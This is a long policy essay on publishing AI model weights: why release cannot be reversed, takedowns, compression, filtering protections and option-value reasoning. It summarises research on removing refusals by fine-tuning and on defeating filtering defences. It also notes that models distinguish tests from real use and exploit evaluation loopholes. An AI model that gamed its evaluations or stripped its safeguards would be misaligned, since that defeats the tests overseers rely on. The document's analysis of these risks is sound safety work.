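# Releasing AI Model Weights: What Cannot Be Undone, and What Withholding Costs

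## The release decision and the claim that only one choice can be undone

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. After training, the developer can post the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model. Or it can keep the weights and let people use the model, if at all, through a service it runs. The usual case for caution is that a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back weights it has published. Many people conclude that a developer should withhold the weights when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is.

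The decision matters more than it did a few years ago because open-weight models are now nearly as good as the best closed ones. In October 2026 the top eight models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed, but open models were only a few months behind, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article.

### What the developer hands over

To train a chatbot, a program first has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Further training then steers the model towards answers that people rate highly. The finished weights are stored in a file. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported that the file was usually under 256 gigabytes at the time, small enough to pass around easily and without a trace. Leading models cost hundreds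 of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. Much of the dispute arises because weights are very expensive to make but nearly free to copy.

To run a model, a person needs the weights, a description of the model's structure, a program that feeds inputs through it, and enough computing power. Outsiders can write the program themselves, so after publication nobody needs the developer's help or permission to use the model.

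"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". Many developers publish weights but keep their training data and code private, and some attach licences that forbid certain uses. Bengio and colleagues rank levels of access, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models with public weights, data and code. The levels in between include use through an app, use through a programming interface, and download of the weights alone. Whether a developer can recall a model depends on whether the weights have left its machines.

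Below that step, the developer offers hosted access, in which users send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. The developer can watch those requests, refuse some of them, close an account, correct a fault for every user at once, or retire the model. Anthropic, for instance, screens queries to its Claude models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, but a downloaded model comes with no such screening. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which has long published its weights, made the same distinction in a risk policy of 3 December 2026 that it took down the next day. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reported that the policy was to assess hosting and publication separately and to test models meant for publication without the protections of DeepSeek's service.

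"Withholding" here means keeping the weights unpublished, whether or not the developer offers hosted access. A withheld model need not be secret, since hundreds of millions of people use models with unpublished weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small set of examples. It lets a developer with modest means adapt an open-weight model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes. It also lets someone undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, or add an ability that the original developer left out. Seger and colleagues judged that the knowledge from a graduate-level course in machine learning would be enough to do this, though more experience would help. Some developers offer fine-tuning as a hosted service, where they can inspect the examples a customer supplies, but nobody inspects the examples used on a private computer.

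Withholding a model's weights does not fully contain its abilities. Competitors can still use the hosted model and train their own models on its outputs, a process called distillation, which can transfer some of its abilities without access to the weights.

### The argument in four steps

The fullest early version of the case for restraint is the one by Seger and colleagues. They wrote that release has no "undo" function if serious harm appears. They recommended that developers and governments recognise some highly capable models as too risky to open, "at least initially", and added that such models might become safe to open later. Laid out as premises, the asymmetry claim runs like this:

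1. Copies of published weights persist, and the developer cannot recall them. (Fact.)
2. A developer that withholds its weights can publish them later. (A fact about what the developer is able to do; a forecast about what it will do and what publication will then achieve.)
3. Waiting will bring better knowledge of how dangerous the model is. (Forecast.)
4. Therefore a developer in doubt should withhold. (Conclusion.)

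Copies of released weights persist, and this is as well established as anything in the field. Hosting sites can delist a model, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies people already have.

OpenAI's first open-weight model in years is an example of late publication. In July 2025 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests because once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", as BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quoted him. His colleague Aidan Clark contrasted the model with hosted products, which a company can retire. "This one can't be deprecated," Clark wrote, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI had no new date then, but it published the model on 5 August (Fortune, 2025).

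Withholding was reversible in that case, over a few weeks, for a developer that had already decided it wanted to publish. This is weak evidence that a delay of several years would be reversible, because by then the company may have changed its mind or its business, the weights may have leaked, or the model may be too old for its publication to do much good. A developer can nearly always post an old file, but posting it late may not do as much good as posting it now, and this is easy to miss when withholding is called "reversible".

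Expecting to learn more about a model's danger is different from expecting the danger to shrink. When Seger and colleagues explain why a model might become safe to open, they point to growing resilience in society and better safety mechanisms, which are reasons to expect the danger to shrink. Knowledge could improve without that happening, since a developer could learn in six months that a model is exactly as dangerous as it feared. Better measurement also takes more than time. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before deployment has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. People have also discovered some abilities of past models only after deployment. Waiting probably teaches most when somebody is using or testing the model in the meantime, so a developer that offers hosted access should learn more than one that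 locks the model away.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs two more: that the new knowledge is worth more than what is lost by waiting, and that it could change the decision. A developer that would make the same choice whatever the tests showed gains nothing by waiting for the results. The claim is better read as a presumption, whose strength depends on quantities that the four lines leave out.

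### Agreement about recall, disagreement about what follows

Supporters of open weights mostly accept that release is permanent. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, wrote that "open release of model weights is irreversible" and listed the inability to rescind access among five properties that set open models apart. The other four are broader access, greater scope for customisation, the ability to run the model locally, and the developer's inability to monitor use. The paper traced both benefits and risks to these properties. It concluded that nobody could yet say much about the marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with closed models and with older tools such as web search, and found that past studies had not measured this clearly for most kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues therefore called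 for measurement, whereas Seger and colleagues had started from the same premise and urged caution about the most capable models.

The same pattern returned in July 2026, with much larger interests behind it. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter defending open weights (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards. By 27 July, Anthropic was the only major laboratory that had not signed, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026).

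The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), cited here from a copy hosted by Microsoft, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that the original developer loses control of them on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its signatories still reject prohibition. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that many independent teams will find and fix more faults than a few companies would. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a handful of them concentrates the danger.

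Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026). He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* that the reply followed criticism from Alex Karp of Palantir, one of the signatories. Amodei wrote, in almost the same words as the signatories, that weights "cannot be withdrawn" once released, and gave this as one reason why open models may carry more risk than closed ones.

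In the full statement, Anthropic disputes the letter's assertions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main worry is biology. Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. He wants the tests to determine whether an open model poses extra risk, rather than having anyone decide in advance.

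Amodei's position is closer to "in doubt, test first" than to "in doubt, withhold", and it depends on the forecast that tests can reveal the danger in a reasonable time. If they can, acting on the asymmetry claim requires only a short wait. If they cannot, his position needs a default for doubtful cases, and the statement does not name one. The letter also has a gap. Its signatories favour protections tied to demonstrated harms, but if a harm shows up only after publication, the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

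Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a specific policy, but they hold that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, including what a hostile user could do by fine-tuning. They describe marginal risk as one way to judge a release, but warn that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can add up to a large increase. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed, with demonstrated safety and the context of use determining the tier. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, starts from the same loss of control and asks where governments can still intervene.

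Permanence makes the effects of a release matter more, whether they are good or bad, so it does not by itself divide supporters of release from opponents. A hospital that has built its records system on a downloaded model has good reason to be glad that no company can switch the model off, while someone who expects attackers to gain most would see the same fact as the worst thing about release.

### Why it matters who decides

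A further asymmetry concerns the number of people who can act. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everybody. This can happen without bad motives. If each party judges honestly but with some error, the most optimistic one decides for the rest. The paper notes that the problem is worse when nobody can reverse the act.

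If several developers hold models with the same dangerous ability, a single release makes that ability public, however cautious the others are. One developer's decision to withhold its weights does not stop the others from releasing theirs. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how open releases from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have continued even though American laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed.

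This both strengthens and weakens the asymmetry claim. It strengthens the case for care before a release, since the developer is choosing on behalf of people who had no say. It also weakens the case that restraint achieves anything, since withholding delays only those who have no other route to a comparable ability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) develops this second point into a formal model. Which effect is larger depends on how far ahead the model is. A developer is deciding for everyone if its model can do something dangerous that no other available model can, but its choice to release or withhold makes little difference if the model only matches what people can already download.

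The obvious remedy is to give others a say in the decision, but openness alone does not do that. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes making a model accessible to everyone from letting the people affected decide whether to make it accessible. Its example is Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, who defended publishing the company's models by arguing that no "centralised, unelected entity" should control such powerful technology. He did not discuss who should make such a high-stakes decision, and in practice his own company made it. Shared decisions can also fail. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one party can veto an action, the most pessimistic party decides for the whole group, which may then block actions that would have done good.

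### The questions to settle

Anyone making or judging a release decision can test the claim that only one choice can be undone by examining its premises and then what they leave out. The first question is what nobody can take back once copies are out, and what a developer, a hosting site or a government can still do. The second is how much waiting is worth, which depends on what the developer could learn and whether it would change the developer's choice. The third is whether the danger of a given release fades as stronger models appear, so that a permanent act has only a temporary effect.

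Withholding weights may also do lasting harm, for example by concentrating control in a way that later publication would not undo. Withheld weights may also leak, or another holder may publish something equivalent, and either event changes how much withholding achieved. It then matters whether the delay holds back attackers or defenders longer. The last practical question is which terms of release, such as stages, early access for defenders or conditions fixed in advance, keep the most choices open. No one can say how much doubt should count in favour of keeping the weights until these questions are answered.

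## What can and cannot be taken back after weights are published

Calling a release "irreversible" groups together several losses, some more complete than others. A developer that regrets a release might want to destroy the copies people hold, make further copies hard to find, repair a fault in the model, see who is using it and for what, or undo harm it has already caused. The table shows how far each is possible for released weights and for a hosted model, since many developers would offer hosted access instead.

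| What someone might want to take back | Published weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| Existing copies | Out of reach | No outside copies, barring a leak |
| Easy access to copies | Hosting sites can reduce it | The developer can end access at once |
| Faults in the model | Repairs reach users who choose to install them | Repairs reach every user |
| Sight of how people use it | Gone, except where a company runs the model for others | Kept while the service runs |
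| Harm already done | Permanent | Permanent |

### Copies, and how easily people find them

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model that Runway created with funding from Stability AI, shows what a takedown can achieve. It was trained using LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion images and captions. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index included links to images of child sexual abuse. People were already using the model to make such images, sometimes after fine-tuning it on pictures of particular victims. Thiel wanted reputable platforms to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download (Fortune, 2023).

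LAION, the nonprofit behind the index, took it offline immediately, but the model stayed up for another eight months. Runway removed it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at the end of August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, though a Berkeley researcher had asked the company days earlier why the model was still there. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down itself, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

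Runway's copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 was taken down from Hugging Face only after the model had spread widely. A data scientist at the Integrity Institute counted more than six million downloads from the site in the preceding month, the most of any image generator there. That figure overstates the number of people, since programs often fetch the same file repeatedly, but even a small fraction of it means a great many private copies. The model and hundreds of derivatives also remained on Civitai, another hosting site. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data had gone into the model and would remove it only on evidence of misuse. On Hugging Face, a user posted a notice headed *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, advising anyone who relied on Runway's copy to use another one.

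The takedown broke programs that fetched the model from Runway's address and removed the model from the most obvious place for a newcomer to look. Neither news account gives data on whether abuse fell afterwards, and there is no strong reason to think it fell much, because the people making these images already had the model or knew where to get it. An earlier removal would have left fewer copies in circulation. Removing derivatives is also difficult, because each carries most of the original's weights under a different name, so a site has to work out which models they are.

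Unlike the model, LAION's index was cleaned. LAION worked with Stanford and with anti-abuse groups in Canada and Britain to delete more than 2,000 links, and published a clean version. New models can be trained on the clean index, but the cleaning did not change models already trained on the old one, and Thiel said the next step was to withdraw those "tainted models". It is uncertain how much the illegal images influenced them. According to the Stanford paper, as quoted by 404 Media, the images did not necessarily change the output drastically, because a model can combine the concepts of children and sexual activity anyway, but they probably had some influence.

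### Repairs and monitoring

A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working and their owners decide whether to switch. The repair matters most for users who regard the fault as a feature, and they are the least likely to install it. Stability AI said it had put safeguards into the versions after 1.5 and filtered their training data, yet users still downloaded 1.5 more than any other image generator on Hugging Face. The Stanford researchers had identified 1.5 as the most popular model for making explicit images, and its light filtering was presumably part of the appeal.

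A larger example is Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026. It was then the strongest open-weight model. An upgraded version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in October. Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data before releasing the new weights, Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even if the removal worked exactly as Moonshot intended, anyone who wants the hacking skills can keep using K3, giving up only whatever improvements K3.1 Pro has in other areas.

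Users can also remove the refusals that a developer trained into a model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that fine-tuning typically changes how a model responds by adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, so a little more fine-tuning brings them back. The paper reports that people can consistently undo existing protections of this type within several hundred training steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights. Some protections also fail when users adapt the model to an ordinary new task without trying to remove them.

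The developer can no longer monitor use either, but other companies may still see some of it. Many people who want an open-weight model have no suitable computer and pay a company to run it for them. One such company, Umans, was serving K3 on the day of publication without any arrangement with Moonshot. It used "a public download" like everyone else, as it explained in *Kimi K3 from day zero*. Such a company can screen requests and close accounts much as the original developer would. But its customers can switch to a competitor that doesn't screen, or run the model themselves, so this monitoring mainly catches careless users.

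### What ending a hosted service leaves behind

Hosted access can end overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, as Khawam recounts.

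But the shutdown did not take back anything the models had already produced. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of releasing data and models under European privacy law. The provider of a query service can withdraw it, they write, "although answers already given remain with those who received them". If a hosted model has helped someone find a flaw in a bank's software, that person still knows about the flaw after the service closes. A competitor that has trained its own model on the answers also keeps that model.

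How much this narrows the difference depends on the type of harm. Some harms need a steady supply of outputs, such as new messages for fraud or new abusive images. Closing a hosted service stops the people causing these harms, at least until they find a substitute, whereas a downloaded model keeps producing outputs for as long as anyone runs it. Other harms may need only one good answer, such as the missing step in making a pathogen. In those cases, being able to switch the model off later helps little, and hosting helps because the developer can refuse the request or notice a suspicious series of questions before the last one. Hosting a model with weak screening therefore has less of an advantage over publishing its weights than the word "reversible" suggests.

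A developer that hosts its model usually has some record of who asked for what, so after discovering a problem it can warn people or help investigators. Once the weights are released, the developer may never learn that its model contributed to harm.

### Where licences and export controls still apply

A developer that publishes weights under a licence can withdraw permission from anyone who breaks the terms. This works on identifiable organisations with something to lose. A hospital or a cloud company would probably stop if it learned it was in breach. An anonymous criminal would ignore the notice, and the developer probably couldn't deliver one anyway, because it no longer sees how people use the model. Licences are therefore much better at controlling commercial use than at preventing the misuse that worries people most.

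Export controls also work best before publication, even though they have a government behind them. Governments have hesitated to apply them to open models even at that stage. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025, which its successor rescinded in May, covered the weights of certain closed models and excluded published ones. A piece in Just Security argued against extending controls to open models because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded one, which would end the open access that publishing is meant to provide, and because the controls would do little about misuse at home. The US Constitution may also limit such controls. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

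Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, where a government can find somebody who controls access to something users need. The July dispute over Chinese open models shows how easily a government might pick the wrong one. Tech Policy Press reported that some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation from American models. Anthropic replied that the reported ban on use by American companies would not reduce the risk of cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". That seems right about misuse, but a ban might still serve another purpose, such as avoiding dependence on a foreign supplier. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away and selling "the stack around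 it", meaning the products and services that go with a model. A government can regulate sales of those services even though it cannot recall the weights.

Abuse of published weights can still be limited through the large hosting sites, the companies that rent out computers, and the businesses that turn a model into a product. "Undressing" services, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, are an example of such businesses. In December 2023 researchers at the analytics firm Graphika found dozens of these services, many of which ran on open-source image generators. Users could find them through Google and pay by credit card. An article in IEEE Spectrum called for app stores to remove the tools, search engines to block them and payment companies to cut them off, and San Francisco's city attorney sued to shut down a group of such websites. These measures leave the weights in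 circulation but make abuse less convenient and less profitable. That can matter a good deal when the abuser is a business or a casual customer, but it doesn't stop a skilled person working alone with a downloaded file.

### How far computing needs limit use

Very few people own the equipment now needed to run the largest open models, and the files are of little use without it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (usually called parameters), which occupy 1.56 terabytes, about six times the upper end of the usual range in 2023. The model divides much of its network into 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each small piece of text, so it does far less arithmetic than its size implies. Memory is the main obstacle, because the machine must keep all 896 experts ready in case the next piece of text needs different ones.

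Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends systems with 64 or more specialised processors for serving many users efficiently, but the minimum needed to run the model is much lower. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that K3 just fits on a single Nvidia machine with eight B300 processors, but needs at least 16 of the previous generation, the B200. For a few days, then, only companies, universities and governments could in practice run K3. If that had lasted, a government would have had a manageable number of machines to watch.

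Compression weakened the limit almost at once. Each weight is a number, and rounding the numbers more coarsely makes the file smaller at some cost in quality. The software company Unsloth applied heavier rounding to some parts of K3 than to others and reported the results in Unsloth's *Kimi K3*:

| Version of K3 | Size | Picks the same next token as the original | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
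| Full precision | 1,560 GB | Reference | 1.46 |
| Moderate compression | 861 GB | 90% | 1.74 |
| Heavy compression | 594 GB | 79% | 2.58 |

A token is a word or a piece of one, and perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. The heavily compressed version needs about 610 GB of memory. Unsloth lists two desktop set-ups that can run it, Nvidia's DGX Station and an Apple Mac Studio connected to a second device with 128 GB. Both are expensive, but a determined individual or a small group could buy them. Another volunteer, qtum, who published *Kimi K3 GGUF*, ran compressed versions on one server with eight older H100 processors and two terabytes of ordinary memory.

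Heavy compression lowers the model's quality. The compressed model disagrees with the original on about one token in five, and small errors may build up in a long task, such as planning and carrying out a network attack. Unsloth's comparison covers only text prediction, so it doesn't settle how well the compressed versions handle such tasks. Compression also takes skill. Unsloth measured a slightly larger competing version and found a perplexity of nearly 55, which makes it more or less useless. But only one person has to compress the model well, since everyone else can download the result.

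Renting weakens the limit further. Google Cloud published instructions for running K3 on two or four of its linked machines. The rental marketplace Vast.ai says in its guide *Kimi K3* that the hardware is too expensive for many teams to own, and offers it by the hour. Rental companies could still restrict access, because they know who is paying and could check customers' identities, but they generally do not see what customers ask the model to do.

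The cost of running a given model also falls after release, partly because outsiders improve the software. On 16 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, vLLM ran K3 at 118 tokens a second for a single user, and at 370 after the vLLM team added a small model that drafts text for K3 to check. An independent programmer rewrote one of K3's components to run faster on older processors, and the vLLM team tested the improvement on newer ones within a day. Better hardware also lowers the cost, as the drop from sixteen processors to eight in one generation shows. A model's large size therefore delays wide use, and during that time fewer people can run the model and a government has fewer places to watch. Size is not a permanent safeguard, because people who have already downloaded the weights will still have them when the machines become cheap.

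### Making a release safer in advance

Developers can do little after publishing a model's weights, so it makes sense to do more beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, ran the most thorough public test of this idea. Training a model not to output dangerous information is easy to undo, so they tried to keep the model from learning that information in the first place.

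The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. First, a program searched each document for terms from a list that a model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small language model then read the rest and judged whether each document concerned the unwanted subject or was ordinary biology. This kept the filtering to less than 1% of the computing used for training. The researchers then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on the full text and some on filtered text. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

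They measured the effect with a public set of questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on this test, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. The team therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and in a second version scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and they matched the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

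The team then attacked its own models, mainly by training them further on the material the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Filtering held up more than ten times better than the protections added after training. It also survived harmless fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, which quickly undid "circuit breaking", a leading alternative that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

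This is the best evidence so far that a developer can build in a protection that lasts after it loses control of the model, but the protection has limits, some of which the team demonstrated. A filtered model doesn't know the dangerous facts, but it can use them if someone supplies them. When the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer, it answered well. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but combining further training with supplied passages defeated every defence they tried. The researchers point out that someone who can search for the information could read it without a model's help. That is fair for single facts, but less reassuring for a capable model that can connect many documents and explain them to a beginner.

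The attack also took only about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at three dollars an hour for each. A state or a well-funded group could spend thousands of times as much, and the study does not show what would happen then. The models were about four hundred times smaller than K3, and the questions tested knowledge of facts, but making a weapon takes other abilities as well. Filtering should also work better for some dangers than for others. Knowledge of dangerous viruses is in a fairly distinct body of literature, while skill at hacking overlaps heavily with skill at programming, which developers want their models to have. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro is a test of that harder case.

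To use filtering, a developer who already has a finished model would have to train it again. Modular training may offer a way around this. The model stores its knowledge of a chosen subject in a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete before publishing. One training run could then yield a full version for vetted customers of a hosted service and a reduced version for everyone else. In its July statement, Anthropic mentioned its recent research on modular training with the company AE Studio and said such methods may be promising for open-weight models. The approach depends on how cleanly the knowledge separates, because any that has spread into the shared part of the network remains in the published file.

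Both methods rely on tests, whose results can be hard to interpret. Brännvall and colleagues discuss this problem for tests of whether a published model reveals personal data from its training. If an attempt to extract such data fails, the data may be safe, or the attempt may have been too weak. They imagine a company that tests a model, finds no significant leakage across the training records as a whole, and publishes it. A person whose data was used in training then asks for erasure. The test provided very little information about any single individual, and if the company has deleted its training data, it cannot run the necessary comparison again.

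For this one problem, differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee, which is stronger than a test. Roughly, it guarantees that the finished model would have come out nearly the same without any one person's data. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. The guarantee holds against any attacker, whatever else that attacker knows, so it stays valid after the developer has lost control of the weights. However, it makes the model less accurate, and stronger protection reduces accuracy further.

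The guarantee does not cover dangerous abilities. It limits the influence of any one person's records, but a model learns virology from thousands of papers by different people. It could learn the subject even if each paper had almost no influence. A developer that relies on filtering has test results instead of a proof, and those results cover only the attacks that testers tried before publication. Attackers can work on the published file for years, with tools the testers did not have.

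## Working out what the choice to wait is worth

Economists have studied the timing of irreversible choices since the 1970s, mostly in decisions about forests, factories and pollution. Their theory is the best support for the asymmetry claim, because it shows that postponing an irreversible act can be right even when the act's expected benefits exceed its expected costs. It also identifies cases where postponing is a mistake.

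### The theory of irreversible decisions

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the central idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result that year. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) describes Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest, which the authorities can keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Nobody yet knows how much each use will be worth in future. The authorities can still permit logging later if they keep the forest for now, but if they permit logging, they lose the forest for good. Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners should adjust the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "to reflect the loss of options it entails".

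Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves another choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for two periods. Let V be the net value of acting in the second period, which nobody knows in the first. Someone who waits and learns V will act only if V is positive. Someone who waits without learning anything has to go by the average of V. Option value is the difference between these two positions:

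Option value = average of max(V, 0) − max(average of V, 0)

Here "max" means the larger of the two amounts in brackets, and zero is the value of not acting. The result is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore information that doesn't help. It is zero if nothing learned by waiting would change the decision. The argument doesn't depend on the decision-maker disliking risk, since it compares averages throughout.

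Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) goes through one of their examples. A factory costs 1,600 to build and will make one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for 200 today, and next year the price will either rise to 300 or fall to 100, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600 on average, so an ordinary calculation favours it. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale. Committing today to build next year, whatever the price, would be worth only 545. The difference between the two waiting plans comes entirely from the chance to avoid building a factory that loses money.

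### A model that may be dangerous

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can publish the weights now or in a year. Values are in arbitrary units, with zero as the value of keeping the weights unpublished while offering hosted access. Openness is worth 10 to society in the first year and 20 over all later years. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, and if it is, society loses 100 if the weights ever become public. After one year the developer will know whether the model is dangerous.

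| Plan | If the model is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 30 | −70 | 10 |
| Wait a year, then publish only if safe | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Wait a year, then publish regardless | 20 | −80 | 0 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Publishing now passes a simple cost-benefit test, because benefits of 30 exceed the expected loss of 20. Waiting is still better by 6. A developer that waits avoids the whole expected loss of 20 but gives up the first year's benefits of openness, worth 10, and the later benefits in the dangerous case, worth 4 on average.

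Economists measure option value in two ways, which give different numbers in the example. Fisher's formula gives 16, since waiting is worth 16 with the knowledge and nothing without it. Dixit and Pindyck compare the best plan for someone who may wait with the best plan for someone who must decide at once, which gives 16 − 10 = 6. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two measures were equivalent. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* recounts that later work found an error in the proof. Fisher conceded in 2005 that the measures agree only in special cases. The 6 is more useful for a release decision because it is what society gains if the developer is free to wait. The 16 is the value of the information once the developer has decided to wait, and it does not subtract the 10 that publishing now would have brought.

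Waiting is the better choice in this example only because of the numbers used. The next table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, for publishing now to be as good as waiting.

| Assumption | Base example | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous | 20% | 12.5% |
| Loss if a dangerous model becomes public | 100 | 70 |
| Value of openness in the first year | 10 | 16 |
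| Share of dangerous models that a year of testing identifies | 100% | 62.5% |
| Chance that the developer will publish a safe model after waiting | 100% | 62.5% |
| Later value of openness if publication comes a year late | 20 | 12.5 |

If the chance of danger is below 12.5%, the developer should publish now, even though it is unsure whether the model is dangerous. Above 30%, even the simple test rules out publishing now. The theory changes the decision only between those two figures, so withholding whenever there is doubt is too broad a rule, even when every other assumption favours waiting.

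Two models can also pass the simple test by the same margin and call for different decisions. Suppose the chance of danger is only 2% but the loss would be 1,000. The expected loss is still 20 and publishing now is still worth 10, but waiting is worth 19.6. If the chance is 50% and the loss is 40, waiting is worth only 10, the same as publishing now, so the developer might as well publish. Waiting therefore adds the most value when the harm is unlikely but enormous, as people fear with engineered pathogens, provided a year of study can rule it out.

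### What the developer can learn, and how

Perfect knowledge after a year is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that testing identifies only half of dangerous models, though it never flags a safe one. After a clean result, the chance of danger falls from 20% to about 11% and the developer publishes. Waiting for this test is worth 8 overall, less than the 10 from publishing now. False alarms also reduce the value of waiting because they lead the developer to withhold safe models. If a test identifies 90% of dangerous models but also flags 30% of safe ones, waiting is worth 9.6, still less than publishing now. Anyone who argues for delay therefore needs to say which tests the developer will run and roughly how often they go wrong.

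Some dangers may also emerge only when people use the model. Gans (2024) compares two ways of learning about harms in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In "lab learning", people learn about harms over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans notes that Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) made this assumption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They concluded that society should adopt a risky technology gradually. In "learning by doing", only real use reveals the harm, and wider use is more likely to reveal it.

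In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely society adopts AI in each of two periods. Suppose that in each period, without discounting, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. If the planner can't learn whether the technology is harmful, it should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If use reveals the harm and the planner can then reverse course, full adoption in the first period makes sense up to a 40% chance, because it also shows whether to continue in the second.

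If the planner cannot reverse course, partial adoption may be best. At a 20% chance of harm, the model implies adoption at two-thirds of full scale, which is less than the planner would choose if there were nothing to learn. At a 28% chance, it implies adoption at a little over two-fifths of full scale, whereas a planner with nothing to learn would adopt nothing. Irreversibility thus makes an optimistic planner more careful, but a pessimistic one may still do well to accept some permanent exposure in order to learn more about the risk.

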